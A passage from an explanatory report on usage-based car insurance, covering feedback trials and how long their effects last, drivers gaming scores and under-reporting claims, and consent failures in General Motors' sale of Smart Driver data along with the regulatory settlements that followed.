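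Feedback can also make driving worse. Choudhary, Shunko and Netessine (2021), in *Does Immediate Feedback Make You Not Try as Hard?*, found that letting drivers see simple feedback soon after each trip led to worse driving on average. *Nudging Drivers to Safety* (Choudhary, Shunko and colleagues, 2019) describes a further experiment with 1,069 drivers in India. After each trip, the app compared the driver's score with their personal best, personal average or previous trip, and urged them to beat it or keep improving.

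In this experiment, feedback worked when it came with a suitable goal. Comparisons with the personal best and the personal average each raised scores by about 0.18 standard deviations with no money involved, enough to move a driver from the middle of the group to about the 57th percentile. Comparison with the previous trip had no detectable effect. A single trip is a poor target because traffic may have been unusually light or heavy, whereas a personal best or average is steadier.

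Choudhary and colleagues used machine learning to find which drivers responded to which comparison. Good drivers who rarely checked their feedback gained most from the personal best, while poor drivers who checked often gained most from the personal average. They estimate that matching the message to the driver would increase the effect by nearly 11 per cent, from about 0.18 to 0.20 standard deviations. In Kinnear's *From Pricing Risk to Preventing Harm*, a psychologist describes a six-month trial with 5,000 insurance customers that compared AI-written personal coaching with standard feedback. Such programmes are more like the recommenders discussed earlier, because they use data on people's reactions to choose what to show them.

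It is less clear whether the most dangerous drivers respond. In Delgado's trial, the quarter of drivers who used their phones most did not improve. *Incentive-Based Telematics and Driver Safety*, a study of drivers in reward challenges, found that average-risk drivers sped less often and by smaller margins, while high-risk drivers mainly sped by smaller margins. But in India the worse drivers improved more with both successful messages. A target of beating the average may discourage drivers who are far below it, while improving on their own past performance remains achievable.

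Delayed rewards can fail simply because drivers may not stay with the insurer long enough to receive them. In *The public health implications of telematic technologies*, a British interview study, one driver called the promised saving "pointless" because it would arrive the following year, when they planned to shop around for another insurer.

### What happens when the programme ends

In the Pennsylvania trial, the three groups kept their lead over the control group for the six weeks after the feedback and rewards stopped. The results for individual behaviours became less certain, and only the assigned-goal group still had significantly fewer hard brakes and rapid accelerations than the control group. But the estimates had mostly changed little, and estimates from six weeks of driving are less precise than those from twelve.

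Other studies differ on whether improvements last:

| Study | Length of programme | Follow-up | Result afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delgado and colleagues (phone use) | 7 weeks | About 40 days on average | No detectable effect |
| Ebert and colleagues (phone use, with games) | 10 weeks | 25 to 65 days | Improvement lasted |
| Ebert and colleagues (Pennsylvania trial) | 12 weeks | 6 weeks | Improvement mostly lasted |
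| Jin and Vasserman (insurance claims) | Up to 6 months | Later six-month periods | Claims rose |

The two longer trials had more lasting effects, perhaps because drivers had more time to form habits. But three trials are too few to establish this, and they differed in other ways. For instance, drivers in the ten-week trial still had their phone mounts when it ended. Length also cannot explain the insurance result, since the insurer monitored drivers for longer than any of the trials did and their claims still rose.

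A more promising explanation is that the app kept recording during follow-up in all three trials, whereas the insurer's monitoring had ended. In the Pennsylvania trial, drivers received $5 a week to keep the app running. Suppose being watched cuts hard braking by 10 per cent in every group, and feedback and money cut it by a further 20 per cent. Comparing the groups would reveal only the second reduction, which could still be intact six weeks later. When the recording stopped, the first reduction might disappear at once. The second might too, if drivers brake gently because they have learnt what the app counts and know it is still counting.

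Ebert and colleagues suggest that their result should partly reassure insurers who fear that customers will return to their old driving habits after the rating period. The reassurance is limited because the trial never observed anyone driving without the app. Researchers can hardly observe such driving, since they need a recording to count hard brakes, and secret recording would be unethical. Insurance claims don't have this problem, because insurers collect them whether or not a device is in the car.

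How long drivers are followed could also explain part of the conflict. For example, a programme might cut risky driving by 20 per cent, with the full reduction lasting for six weeks after the programme ends and then fading steadily to nothing over the next eight. A six-week follow-up would find that the change had lasted, but an insurer looking at the first six months after the programme would see an average reduction of less than 8 per cent.

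The trial's incentives and participants also differed from those of ordinary insurance programmes. According to Ebert and colleagues, real customers save about $250 a year on average, and once the insurer has set the discount, careful driving no longer increases it. If people drive carefully mainly for the money, they could relapse more when a larger reward ends abruptly. The trial's volunteers had answered an advert that told them to "be safer", and 90 per cent had been to college, so they may have cared more than ordinary insurance customers about improving for its own sake.

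Finally, the trial counted risky manoeuvres and the insurer counted claims. Drivers could keep braking gently and still have more crashes, for example if they used their phones more. Ebert estimates that enrolling every American driver in such a programme could prevent 300,000 of more than 6 million crashes a year, or about 5 per cent. The trial provides no evidence of fewer crashes. In the exit survey, about 5.2 per cent of drivers reported a crash in the previous 18 weeks, both in the control group and in the other three groups combined. The margin of error is roughly 2.6 percentage points, so the programme could have prevented many crashes or none. By a rough calculation, detecting a 5 per cent reduction over 18 weeks would take more than 100,000 drivers in each group.

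### Habit, learning or temporary compliance

A driver who is only complying with the programme should improve almost as soon as monitoring starts and relapse almost as soon as it ends. The jump in scores in the second week of Soleymanian and colleagues' data fits this pattern, as does the rise in claims after monitoring. A driver who learns a skill, such as keeping at least three seconds behind the car in front (one of the Pennsylvania trial's weekly tips), should improve more gradually and keep the skill. The slower gains up to week 11 in Soleymanian and colleagues' data could reflect such learning, but they could equally reflect drivers trying harder as the updated discount approached.

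A habit forms through repetition and then continues without a reward, but it can fade when circumstances change. The Pennsylvania results fit habit best, since the improvement outlasted both the feedback and the money, but drivers may also have been complying because the app was still recording them. The evidence as a whole suggests that some of the change depends on the programme and some continues for at least a few weeks without the rewards. No study has established how much of the change remains after a year.

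Even a lasting habit may not mean that a driver's preferences have changed. Someone may go on braking gently without thinking about it and still enjoy driving fast. Over 90 per cent of the Pennsylvania drivers said they would like to stay in the programme, but the control group, who had received payments without feedback, were just as keen.

An Australian trial may test persistence better. Its protocol, *FEEDBACK trial* (Stevenson, Mortimer and colleagues, 2023), uses crashes as the main outcome and includes a test of whether any benefit continues after the feedback and payments stop. The drivers are novices in four states, according to the Shire of Goomalling's *FEEDBACK Trial* (2025), and the programme lasts 28 weeks, more than twice as long as the one in Pennsylvania.

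## Do drivers become safer or only better at the score?

Most of the feedback trials measured hard braking, speeding or phone use instead of crashes. These are proxies, and paying people to improve a proxy can change what it indicates. Economists call this problem *Goodhart's law*, after Charles Goodhart. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) write in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* that once a proxy becomes a goal in itself, it is no longer a useful measure.

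The drivers Jin and Vasserman studied knew which habits lowered their scores, yet those with the best scores later made far fewer insurance claims than those with the worst, so the score still distinguished safe drivers from risky ones. But the ranking would stay accurate even if every driver gamed the score by the same amount, so this doesn't show that the drivers who raised their scores became any safer.

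### How a score steers effort

In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, a person divides a limited amount of effort among several actions. The evaluator can't see the actions, only certain measurements that they affect, and combines these into a score. In the simplest case the score is a weighted sum:

H = β₁F₁ + β₂F₂ + …

Each F is a measurement, and each β is the weight on that measurement. The person chooses the mix of actions that gives the highest H. The main example is a student who can study, cheat on the test or copy the homework, and its numbers are easy to apply to driving.

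A driver can cut hard braking by keeping further back, which lowers the risk of a crash. Running amber lights, or braking too softly when the car in front stops, also cuts the count but raises the risk. Suppose the score counts hard brakes and perhaps rapid accelerations too, and the driver will put up with a fixed amount of extra bother. Keeping more distance reduces both counts, because the driver no longer keeps surging forward to close the gap. Joining motorways slowly reduces rapid accelerations, at the cost of merging into much faster traffic. For the same amount of bother, the options might compare like this:

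| Change of habit | Hard brakes avoided a day | Rapid accelerations avoided a day | Crash risk | Points if a brake costs 4 and an acceleration 0 | Points if they cost 4 and 1 | Points if they cost 4 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep more distance | 2 | 2 | Falls | 8 | 10 | 16 |
| Run amber lights | 3 | 0 | Rises | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Join motorways slowly | 0 | 3 | Rises | 0 | 3 | 12 |

If the score penalizes only braking, or adds just a small penalty for acceleration, running amber lights is the best way to raise it. If the two penalties are equal, keeping more distance works best because it improves both counts, even though it is never the easiest way to improve either one. With these numbers, that holds as long as neither penalty is more than twice the other. Penalties can also be too small to change anything, as may have been the case with the lenient phone score in the Pennsylvania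 trial.

The effort each action takes matters just as much. If adaptive cruise control made it twice as easy to keep a distance, that habit would earn 16 points even when only braking counted. If keeping a distance were twice as hard, so that the same effort avoided only one hard brake and one rapid acceleration, no choice of weights would work. Kleinberg and Raghavan test for this by asking how much effort the driver would need to get the same counts by gaming. In the table, matching one unit of keeping a distance takes 2/3 of a unit of running ambers and 2/3 of a unit of slow merging, or 4/3 units in all, so gaming takes more effort. In the harder case it takes 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3 of a unit, so gaming takes less. They prove that no score that rewards better counts can then get the driver to keep a distance. They also prove that if any such score can produce the behaviour the evaluator wants,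 a weighted sum can, so a more complicated formula won't fix a bad set of measurements.

The online appendix to *Sensor Data and Behavioral Tracking* gives an idea of real weights. Soleymanian and colleagues estimated how one insurer's daily score, which averaged about 62 in the first week, varied with what drivers did. Each hard brake went with a loss of 3.8 points and each mile with a loss of 0.18. A driver would therefore have to cut 21 miles to gain as much as by avoiding one hard brake, and urban customers drove only about 26 miles a day. It is no surprise that they braked less and drove as far as before. (These are statistical estimates, not the insurer's formula. Braking and mileage together explained 58 per cent of the variation in the score.)

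The appendix also suggests that the stakes were low. A point on the average score was worth about 0.19 per cent of the premium, so one fewer hard brake every day would save about 0.7 per cent, or 80 cents on a monthly premium of $110. Few people would knowingly risk a crash for that. The people in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model may care only about the score, but the paper points out that in car insurance both the insurer and the driver want to avoid an accident. Drivers might still take the risk if they don't think of going through a late amber light as dangerous, or if they care more about the score than the money.

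### Why telling the two apart takes causal knowledge

Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, define improvement and gaming by what happens to the true outcome. For a scoring rule f and an outcome Y, such as six months without a crash, they define:

I(f) = average Y after people respond to f − average Y before

The rule encourages improvement if I(f) is above zero, and gaming otherwise. I(f) is an average, so it can be positive even when some drivers get worse. For example, 1,000 drivers might have 50 crashes between them before their insurer introduces a score. Afterwards, 700 of them keep more distance, and their crashes fall from 35 to 28. Another 200 start running amber lights, and their crashes rise from 10 to 13. The remaining 100 ignore the score and still have 5 crashes. The total falls to 46, so the rule counts as encouraging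 improvement, although it has made a fifth of the drivers more dangerous.

The hard part is predicting I(f) before introducing the rule. Miller and colleagues describe a software company that favours job applicants who contribute to open-source projects. Rewarding contributions raises applicants' skill if contributing makes people better programmers, but it produces only more contributions if good programmers simply contribute more. The company's records could look the same in both cases.

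The same question applies to hard braking. If drivers who often brake hard also crash more, the count is useful for setting prices, whatever the reason for the link. But braking hard often prevents a crash. If following too closely causes both the hard stops and the crashes, drivers who leave more room will lower their count and become safer, but those who lower it by hesitating to brake will become more dangerous.

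Miller and colleagues prove that reliably finding rules that encourage improvement requires causal knowledge. They consider a procedure that always finds such a rule if one exists, and apply it to two linked variables. One is treated as the outcome, and people can change only the other. If the procedure finds a rule that works, the variable people can change must be a cause of the outcome. If it finds none, the outcome must influence that variable. Anyone with such a procedure could therefore work out what causes what, which is generally impossible from records alone. The proof assumes that changing a cause can always improve its effect somehow. Good incentives are still possible, but an insurer has to get the causal knowledge from somewhere, such as an experiment.

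Insurers don't always need to limit their scores to causes. Miller and colleagues show that a score based only on a symptom can still bring improvement if the easiest way to change the symptom is to change its cause as well. For example, hard braking may be a good thing to count if the easiest way for drivers to do less of it is to keep their distance from the car ahead.

Later researchers have found ways to get the causal knowledge. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) describes two: experimenting with the rule while it is in use, and treating published rules as natural experiments. If an insurer doubles the penalty for hard braking, for example, drivers change their habits for a reason unrelated to how safe they were before. Their crash rate afterward helps show whether those habits affect safety.

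### Drivers who guess at the formula

Real drivers often don't know what they are responding to. BonusDrive, a programme that the insurer Allianz ran for young drivers in Germany, scored braking, cornering, acceleration, speeding, time of day and type of road. In *Understanding Usability and User Acceptance of Usage-Based Insurance from Users' View*, Quintero and Benenson (2019) analysed 186 customer posts about the programme on Allianz's forum. They also interviewed 18 people recruited through an Austrian university, only one of whom had ever had usage-based insurance.

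Eleven of the posts described dangerous situations caused by drivers trying to get a better score. One customer who drove at 20 kilometres an hour on a winding federal highway angered other motorists, was no safer for it and still didn't get a good rating. In another 39 posts, drivers complained that the score for a trip was not what they had expected. In ten, customers reported that the app had recorded journeys when they weren't driving their own car, including trips by train, by bike and on foot, and a driver can't learn much from scores for those trips.

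Some interviewees expected similar trouble. One thought that drivers who scored less than 100 would try a different style on every trip and pay less attention to the road. Others thought that advice during a trip would distract drivers.

This evidence shows that a score can provoke dangerous driving, but not how often it does. People write to a help forum when something has gone wrong, and nobody compared these customers' crashes with other drivers'. Quintero and Benenson attribute much of the danger to scoring that drivers can't understand, and recommend that insurers explain their criteria.

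### Fewer crashes or fewer reports

A driver can also improve the record after a crash by not reporting it. The best measurement of this comes from insurance that uses no tracking device. Under *experience rating*, a driver's premium depends on past claims, so the claims record is the score. In 2015 China's insurance regulator began to raise the penalties for claims. A driver with one claim in the previous year had paid 10 per cent more than a driver with none, and after the reform the difference was 15 per cent.

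*Experience Rating and Moral Hazard in Insurance Markets* (Li and Zheng, 2024) compares provinces that had the new penalties with provinces that didn't yet, because the reform reached them at different times. It uses more than 7 million policies, a 5 per cent sample of the market. It also compares liability claims, which are hard to hide, with collision claims, which cover damage to the policyholder's own car and are easy not to file.

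| Type of claim | Change in monthly claims per 1,000 policies | Percentage change |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | −2 | −28% |
| Collision | −15 | −52% |

Li and Zheng take the 28 per cent as the fall in crashes. On that basis, for every 100 collision claims before the reform, there were 72 such crashes after it. Drivers claimed for 48 of them and paid for the other 24 themselves. Those 24 account for 46 per cent of the drop of 52 claims, so nearly half of the apparent improvement was a change in reporting.

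This calculation assumes that the reform prevented the same share of both kinds of crash, but the sizes of the claims support it. The average liability claim hardly changed, while the average collision claim grew by about 600 yuan because many small claims had disappeared. A change in customers can't explain this, since Li and Zheng looked only at drivers who bought collision cover throughout. Some of the 28 per cent could still be concealment, because a driver at fault can offer the other motorist cash. But liability claims also fell under China's compulsory cover, where the penalties had not changed.

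A prevented crash leaves everyone better off, but somebody still has to pay for an unreported dent. Both count as savings in an insurer's accounts, so an insurer that judged the reform by collision claims would credit it with almost twice the real reduction in crashes.

### When using the app becomes the target

Insurers increasingly hope their apps will improve driving, but the apps can only do so if customers open them. In *Can Telematics Improve Driving Style?*, Cevolini, Morotti and colleagues (2025) followed 498 new customers of a European insurer for up to 35 weeks. The app scored every trip and showed drivers where they had gone wrong, but good scores earned no reward. Three of the six authors work for the reinsurer Swiss Re, which supplied the data.

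Of the 212 drivers with at least eight weeks of scores, 30 improved over time, 42 got worse and the rest showed no clear change. Even 30 may be too many, because Cevolini and colleagues accepted a trend as real if chance would produce one that strong up to 20 per cent of the time, a looser standard than the usual 5 per cent. If nobody's driving had changed, about 21 of the 212 could have seemed to improve.

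Among the drivers with the lowest scores in their first week, 12 improved and 3 got worse. Cevolini and colleagues point out that bad drivers have more room for improvement. But they sorted drivers by a single week's score, and some of those at the bottom had probably just had a bad week, so their scores would have risen without any coaching.

The link between using the app and driving better was also weak. Drivers who started with the best scores spent the most time on it, perhaps because they enjoyed seeing good scores. Among drivers who started with poor scores, those whose scores were up in a given week had used the app more, but this pattern only partly held over the whole period. Most customers lost interest after the first few weeks.

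Companies that sell these apps are more optimistic. CMT's *Study* of 100,000 American drivers reports that the most engaged of the riskiest drivers cut speeding by 27 per cent, distracted driving by 20 per cent and hard braking by 9 per cent between the first month and the third. Some of the contrast may arise because these drivers were in usage-based insurance programmes, where money is usually at stake. But the app may not have caused the improvement, since a driver who has already decided to slow down may open it more often to watch the score rise. To find out, a company would have to encourage some drivers at random to use the app and compare them with the others.

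An insurer that believes engagement with its app makes drivers safer may be tempted to reward it. Cevolini and colleagues warn that customers would then learn to improve their scores instead of their driving. Time on the app is a proxy for paying attention to feedback, which is only a means to safer driving, so it could easily rise without any improvement in attention or driving. They also imagine a father who manages the app by turning his phone off when he is late for the school run and back on for the calm drive to work. They think that rewarding engagement would work only if the insurer kept the reward secret, and they doubt that it could.

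### Should insurers publish the formula?

Quintero and Benenson want more disclosure because drivers do dangerous things when they have to guess how they are scored. Cevolini and colleagues worry that disclosure lets drivers exploit the rules. Both concerns are reasonable, since a driver needs the same information to improve a score honestly and to game it.

Keeping the formula secret is a poor defence against gaming, and it also raises the question of whether drivers can consent to a formula they haven't seen. Kleinberg and Raghavan note that people can work out a good deal about a formula by watching the evaluator's decisions, and that insiders then have an advantage. Publishing the formula doesn't fully solve the problem either. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends their model to people who may misunderstand both the scoring rule and what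 causes what. A driver who learns that hard braking lowers the score, but not that following too closely causes hard braking, may still choose the wrong remedy.

One alternative is to tell each customer what to change. Fernandes Machado and Huang (2026), in *From Explaining to Enabling*, argue that a useful explanation of a premium has to meet three conditions. The change it recommends must lower the predicted risk, it must be within the customer's control, and the actual result must be likely to meet the target. They tested this on 98,058 artificial records modelled on a Canadian monitoring programme. One record belonged to a high-risk driver who was mostly on the road in the evening rush hour and had at least one extreme acceleration and one extreme braking event per 1,000 miles. The target was fewer than 20 claims a year per 100 such drivers:

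| Recommended change | Predicted claims per 100 drivers a year | Cautious upper estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | 39 |
| Stop extreme acceleration | 18 | 35 |
| Stop extreme acceleration and braking | 12 | 24 |
| Stop extreme braking and avoid rush hours | 10 | 20 |
| Stop both and drive in the morning rush hour instead | 7 | 18 |

All four changes meet the target if the model's uncertainty is ignored, but only the last two meet it on the cautious estimate, which allows for that uncertainty. Across 1,000 drivers and four ways of searching for recommendations, between 0.2 and 3.8 per cent of the recommendations passed this stricter test. Those that passed required 2.7 changes on average, compared with 1.4 without the test.

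The low pass rate is a good reason to be sceptical of an app that promises a lower risk in return for one easy change. But even the recommendations that pass may not make anyone safer. The model has learnt that people who rarely brake hard make fewer claims, but Fernandes Machado and Huang acknowledge that they haven't checked their assumption that changing the habit would change the risk, and that telling customers which values lower a premium can invite gaming. The model would treat a driver who followed the advice by running amber lights just like one who had always kept a safe distance. Some of the advice is also hard to follow. The method treats rush-hour driving as something a customer can control, but Quintero and Benenson's interviewees complained that they couldn't change when they drove without changing how they lived.

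Publishing the formula therefore helps when driving more safely is the easiest way to get a better score. If gaming the formula is easier, secrecy only delays this until drivers find out how the formula works, and the insurer would do better to change what it measures.

### Testing with outcomes outside the score

Miller and colleagues define improvement as the effect of being scored on the true outcome. To measure it, researchers have to compare the crashes of similar drivers with and without a score. Rising scores don't show that drivers have become safer, and neither does a fall in claims that drivers can choose not to file.

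Jin and Vasserman's results come closest to passing this test. They counted liability claims, which did not go into the driving score, so the lower number of claims during monitoring is good evidence that drivers were safer on average while the device was in the car, even if some gamed the score. The trials that counted hard brakes and speeding can't establish this, although there is no sign that their drivers cheated.

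Crashes are rare, so an insurer that wants an earlier warning could record something related to safety and leave it out of the score. Many new cars have radar that measures the distance to the vehicle in front. If hard braking falls and following distances grow, drivers are probably improving. If braking falls but distances stay the same, the insurer should find out what else has changed, perhaps by checking how often its customers drive through amber lights. This check works only while drivers have nothing to gain from it, so an insurer that later adds following distance to the score will need another.

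## What did the monitored drivers agree to?

Drivers who join a monitoring programme may be agreeing to four things: that a company records their driving, that an insurer uses the recordings to set their price, that the company passes the data to others, and that the programme tries to change how they drive. Someone can reasonably accept one of these and refuse another. A driver might record his trips to find out how often he brakes hard, but not want his insurer to see the results. He might accept a price based on them, but not want anyone to sell them. Or he might accept the recording, pricing and sharing without intending to drive differently, because he already expects a good score.

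Medical ethics and privacy law usually set four conditions for valid consent. People must have the information relevant to the decision, understand it, have a real option to refuse, and be able to withdraw later. A programme can meet these conditions for recording drivers and still fail them for something else it does with the data.

### Consent in an ordinary opt-in programme

In the programme that Jin and Vasserman studied, customers chose whether to take part and plugged in the device themselves, so they almost certainly agreed to the recording. The law professor Omri Ben-Shahar, in *Exploring the Resistance to Data Technology*, considers this about as clear as consent can be. An opt-in insurance programme records only the customers who sign up, whereas websites and phone apps often track people until they find the right setting and turn it off, so leaving the tracking on is not a sign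 of agreement.

The customers knew less about how the recordings would affect their price, because the insurer did not disclose its formula. People can validly accept a gamble without knowing how it will turn out, as long as they know roughly what they are betting on. A nurse who works nights, for example, needs to know before joining that night driving counts against her, and this insurer did disclose that. But customers don't always understand what an insurer discloses, as the puzzled customers of Allianz's BonusDrive programme showed.

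Customers could quit without penalty only in the first two months. After that, a driver with a bad score could still avoid the surcharge by switching insurers, because competitors didn't have the recordings. If every insurer could buy the recordings, switching would no longer help. So the value of a driver's right to leave depends partly on who else gets the data.

The insurer was also open about wanting to influence how its customers drove, and anyone who joined could ignore the beeps and pay more. But drivers consented only to the changes they could foresee. Someone who agrees to brake hard less often has not agreed to start hesitating in emergencies. It is also hard to withdraw fully, because a driver who unplugs the device may keep the habits for weeks. Few people would mind if they kept braking gently, but they might mind if a programme had made them anxious about every trip.

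Some US states have turned parts of this into rules. According to Ben-Shahar, the rules include separate consent to monitoring, a right to dispute the data, and a ban on using or selling it for anything except setting premiums.

### How General Motors signed drivers up

The carmaker General Motors (GM) had experience with opt-in monitoring before it launched Smart Driver in 2015. According to a complaint against the company by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), GM and partner insurers had offered insurance plans since 2005 that gave discounts to customers who installed a tracking device from the insurer. Smart Driver instead used equipment already built into the car. It was part of OnStar, GM's service for emergency help and navigation, and GM promoted it as a way to drive more safely.

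Most of what follows comes from complaints by regulators. GM settled those cases, so no court has tested the allegations at trial.

Most customers joined at a dealership while buying a car. According to *In the Matter of General Motors LLC*, a complaint by the US Federal Trade Commission, they went through three screens. On the first, they were asked to accept the terms for OnStar. Anyone who tried to decline saw a warning that this would deactivate all services, including automatic crash response. On the second, a single "I Accept" button covered both Smart Driver and alerts about matters such as low tyre pressure, so nobody could choose the alerts alone. The third summarised what the customer had accepted, listing the alerts but not Smart Driver.

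The FTC also alleges that GM told dealers to describe Smart Driver as one of several notifications that help owners look after their vehicles. *GM settles with 36 states for selling driver data* (Smalley, 2026) reports that dealership employees allegedly received bonuses for enrolling customers, and that GM ranked dealerships against each other by enrolment. The employees explaining the choice therefore had a reason to encourage customers to enrol.

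If these allegations are right, many drivers did not validly consent even to the recording. One customer told GM that they had known about OnStar but had no idea it included tracking, and "definitely would not have selected it". Other drivers knew about Smart Driver and used its app, which awarded badges and counted "streaks" of good driving. They had agreed to be recorded and perhaps to be coached. GM had told them that it collected the data to show them how they drove, and the consent screens did not mention selling it.

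### From the car to the insurer

GM sold the data to two companies, Verisk and LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which compile reports on people for insurers. Oregon's attorney general says the sales to Verisk began in 2015, while the FTC describes a contract from December 2016. The LexisNexis contract followed in 2019. GM supplied names and addresses along with records of events such as hard braking and driving above 80 miles per hour. The reports typically covered six months. Many drivers discovered the reports only after an insurer had refused or cancelled their cover or raised their premium.

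GM also ran an optional insurance discount programme for drivers, and said it would share only anonymous data. The states allege that GM sold identifiable data on everyone in Smart Driver (Constantin, *GM to pay $220m to settle claims it sold Smart Driver data*, 2026). If so, GM sold the data even of drivers who had turned down the discount programme.

The states say that GM made just over $20 million from these sales. Law360's *States Say GM Will Pay $220M To Settle Driver Privacy Claims* reports that the states' claims cover nearly 10.3 million drivers. By those figures, GM made about $2 per driver. Jin and Vasserman valued the average driver's dislike of monitoring at $93. The two figures are only loosely comparable, but the gap suggests that many drivers would have refused if GM had offered them the whole $2.

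GM also told more than 370,000 customers that it was not monitoring them because they were not enrolled, when they were. The states allege that GM later removed these customers from the programme without telling them about the mistake, and left the data it had already sold with the brokers and insurers. Customers who had been told they were not enrolled had no reason to use their right to withdraw. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) alleges that GM offered an opt-out on its website that had no effect on the data going to the two brokers.

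The New York Times reported the sales in March 2024. GM ended its agreements with both brokers that month and closed Smart Driver completely by the end of June.

### The settlements and the open cases

| Date | Brought by | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | FTC | No sharing of driving or location data with consumer reporting agencies for five years; express consent for collecting, using or sharing such data for 20 years, with exceptions such as emergencies |
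| May 2026 | California's attorney general and four district attorneys | $12.75 million, a similar five-year ban, and deletion of stored driving data within 180 days unless drivers consent, with some exceptions |
| October 2026 | 35 states and the District of Columbia | $220 million, limits on the driving data GM collects, and express consent before it collects or shares them |

The FTC finalised the order a year after announcing its case. In letters to people who had commented on the draft, the FTC (2026) explained that GM must get separate consent for each unrelated service or feature and let drivers refuse or withdraw it, so a single button can't cover consent to both tyre alerts and driving records. GM must also ask the companies that received the data to delete it.

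Two trade associations, one for insurers and one for data companies, objected to the five-year ban. The insurers argued that it would harm consumers, limit competition and burden smaller companies. They have a point about competition, because a safe driver whose record only one insurer can see has little bargaining power and could get better offers by showing it to others. But this supports letting drivers share their own records, and the FTC replied that they still can, through an insurer's own app or device. After five years, GM may share the data again with drivers' express consent.

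GM sold Californians' data too, but according to the California Attorney General's *When It Comes to Data Privacy* (2026), their premiums did not rise as a result, probably because state law bars insurers from using driving data to set prices. The ban seems to have protected drivers from higher premiums even though consent had failed, but it also prevents Californians from choosing a programme that might make them safer.

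GM admitted no liability in the California settlement, according to the Los Angeles County District Attorney's *General Motors to Pay $12.75M to Settle California Consumer Protection Lawsuit* (2026), and no wrongdoing in the October settlement. It responded to both in much the same way. A spokesperson said the October agreement "addresses Smart Driver, a product we ended in 2024" and reinforces steps GM has taken to strengthen privacy. The company said it was committed to being clear about what information it uses and what choices customers have.

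Some cases remain open. When GM settled with the states in October, a similar lawsuit that Texas had filed in 2024 was still pending. Texas wants a jury trial and penalties of up to $10,000 per offence. A federal class action in Georgia on behalf of roughly 16 million drivers had not settled by June 2026, according to OpenClassActions' *GM OnStar Data Privacy Lawsuits & $12.75M CA Settlement*. The California settlement still needed court approval when officials announced it.

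These settlements bind GM, but other carmakers collect similar data. Michigan's insurance regulator says insurers there may use third-party data, according to Michigan Public's *General Motors agrees to not sell driver behavior data for five years* (2026).

### What hidden scoring can and cannot do

The Smart Driver case also suggests that scoring drivers without their knowledge is unlikely to make them drive more safely, although nobody has tested this inference. Insurers can use the score to sort drivers and decide what to charge them, but drivers who don't know about the score have no reason to change how they drive because of it.

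Suppose that 80 of an insurer's 100 customers each have a 5 per cent chance of making a claim this year, the other 20 each have a 30 per cent chance, and a claim costs $5,000. If the insurer can't tell them apart, it has to charge everyone $500 to cover its costs. If it buys data that show which drivers are which, it can charge the careful drivers $250 and the risky ones $1,500. The prices now match the risks. But the risky drivers don't know their braking caused the increase, so they drive as before, and the insurer should still expect 10 claims.

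Drivers who used the Smart Driver app got feedback, and some may have improved as a result. But the FTC argues that, given what GM had told them, they would not have expected real-world consequences if they failed to improve. In Delgado and colleagues' trial, feedback clearly affected phone use only when drivers also knew money was at stake. Drivers who found out why their premiums had risen had a reason to change, but by then the insurer had already charged them for months of driving.

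Secrecy even helps an insurer that only wants to sort its customers, because people can't game a score they don't know about. But it harms everyone else, because such a score gives drivers no reason to be more careful. In Jin and Vasserman's model of an opt-in programme, more careful driving produced most of the net gain.

### The case for monitoring as a safety measure

Ben-Shahar thinks regulators worry too much about privacy and too little about the roughly 40,000 people who die on American roads each year. He argues that usage-based insurance cuts fatal accidents by about 30 per cent, and that this benefit far outweighs even the most pessimistic estimate of the harm to privacy. Privacy law usually concerns the person who gives up the data, but a dangerous driver also puts other people at risk without their consent.

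His evidence on deaths is weaker than this suggests. He relies partly on a study by the economists Imke Reimers and Benjamin Shiller, who found that 9 per cent of drivers enrolled soon after a programme's introduction and that fatal accidents fell by 4.61 per cent. If those drivers would otherwise have had 9 per cent of the fatal accidents, the programme must have prevented about half of them to account for the fall. Ben-Shahar accepts that early joiners were probably safer than average, and concludes that the benefit for everyone else could be even larger. But if early joiners would otherwise have had only 6 per cent of the fatal accidents, the programme must have prevented 77 per cent of them. It is hard to believe that a device that records braking could do this, so it is more likely that something else contributed to the fall. He also cites Jin and Vasserman's more reliable figure of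 30 per cent, but it refers to liability claims during monitoring, not to deaths.

He doubts privacy is the main reason people don't join. A consumer group had said it probably was, and he traced its evidence to an online article quoting one driver in San Diego. That is a fair criticism, but Soleymanian and colleagues provide better evidence. They found that more drivers joined after an insurer tightened its limits on the use of location data.

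Ben-Shahar answers the privacy objection by pointing out that nobody has to join, but he also wonders why lawmakers don't make such a beneficial technology compulsory. If they did, they could no longer say that drivers had chosen it, so they would have to defend it on safety alone.

### Who gains from the information

Steinberg (2021) considers the same benefits in *Run for Your Life* and reaches the opposite conclusion. Steinberg accepts that tracking encourages safer behaviour, reduces fraud and brings prices closer to each person's risk, but raises two objections about fairness.

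The first concerns knowledge. Drivers used to know things about their own driving that insurers didn't, while insurers knew far more about how to calculate risks and prices. Tracking removes the drivers' advantage and leaves the insurers' in place. But insurers don't necessarily keep all the benefits. In Jin and Vasserman's model, customers gained more than the insurer did, though their share could shrink if they had fewer insurers to choose from.

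Steinberg's second objection is that the ability to behave safely depends partly on income and other circumstances, so tracking can make existing injustices worse. A cleaner who works nights, for example, can't avoid driving at two in the morning. Ben-Shahar argues that driving data are fairer than what insurers already use. Drivers with poor credit pay 122 per cent more than those with the best, and people on low incomes, who tend to drive less, would gain from prices based on mileage. Both could be right about different parts of the same formula. A charge per mile would help the cleaner if she lives close to work, but a penalty for night driving would hurt her. Steinberg also concedes that income may matter less for safe driving than for exercise, which some life insurers track.

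### Being able to say no

*Trouble with autonomy in behavioral insurance* (Tanninen, Lehtonen and Ruckenstein, 2022) reports what customers of such life insurers thought. It draws on 11 discussions with 46 people about two Finnish policies that included activity trackers and health services. One of the insurers gave customers slightly more cover if they were active enough.

Many participants thought tracking could be good for them, and most did not see it as a threat in itself. They found it acceptable because they could refuse it. One customer, Maria, said she would not have wanted a policy that required her to wear a wristband and hand over her data. Another, Samuel, thought it fair for a private insurer to reward active customers, since nobody had to buy the policy. Others in his group replied that tracking might become compulsory, and that chronically ill people could not choose to be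 more active. By the end of the exchange, Samuel agreed with them.

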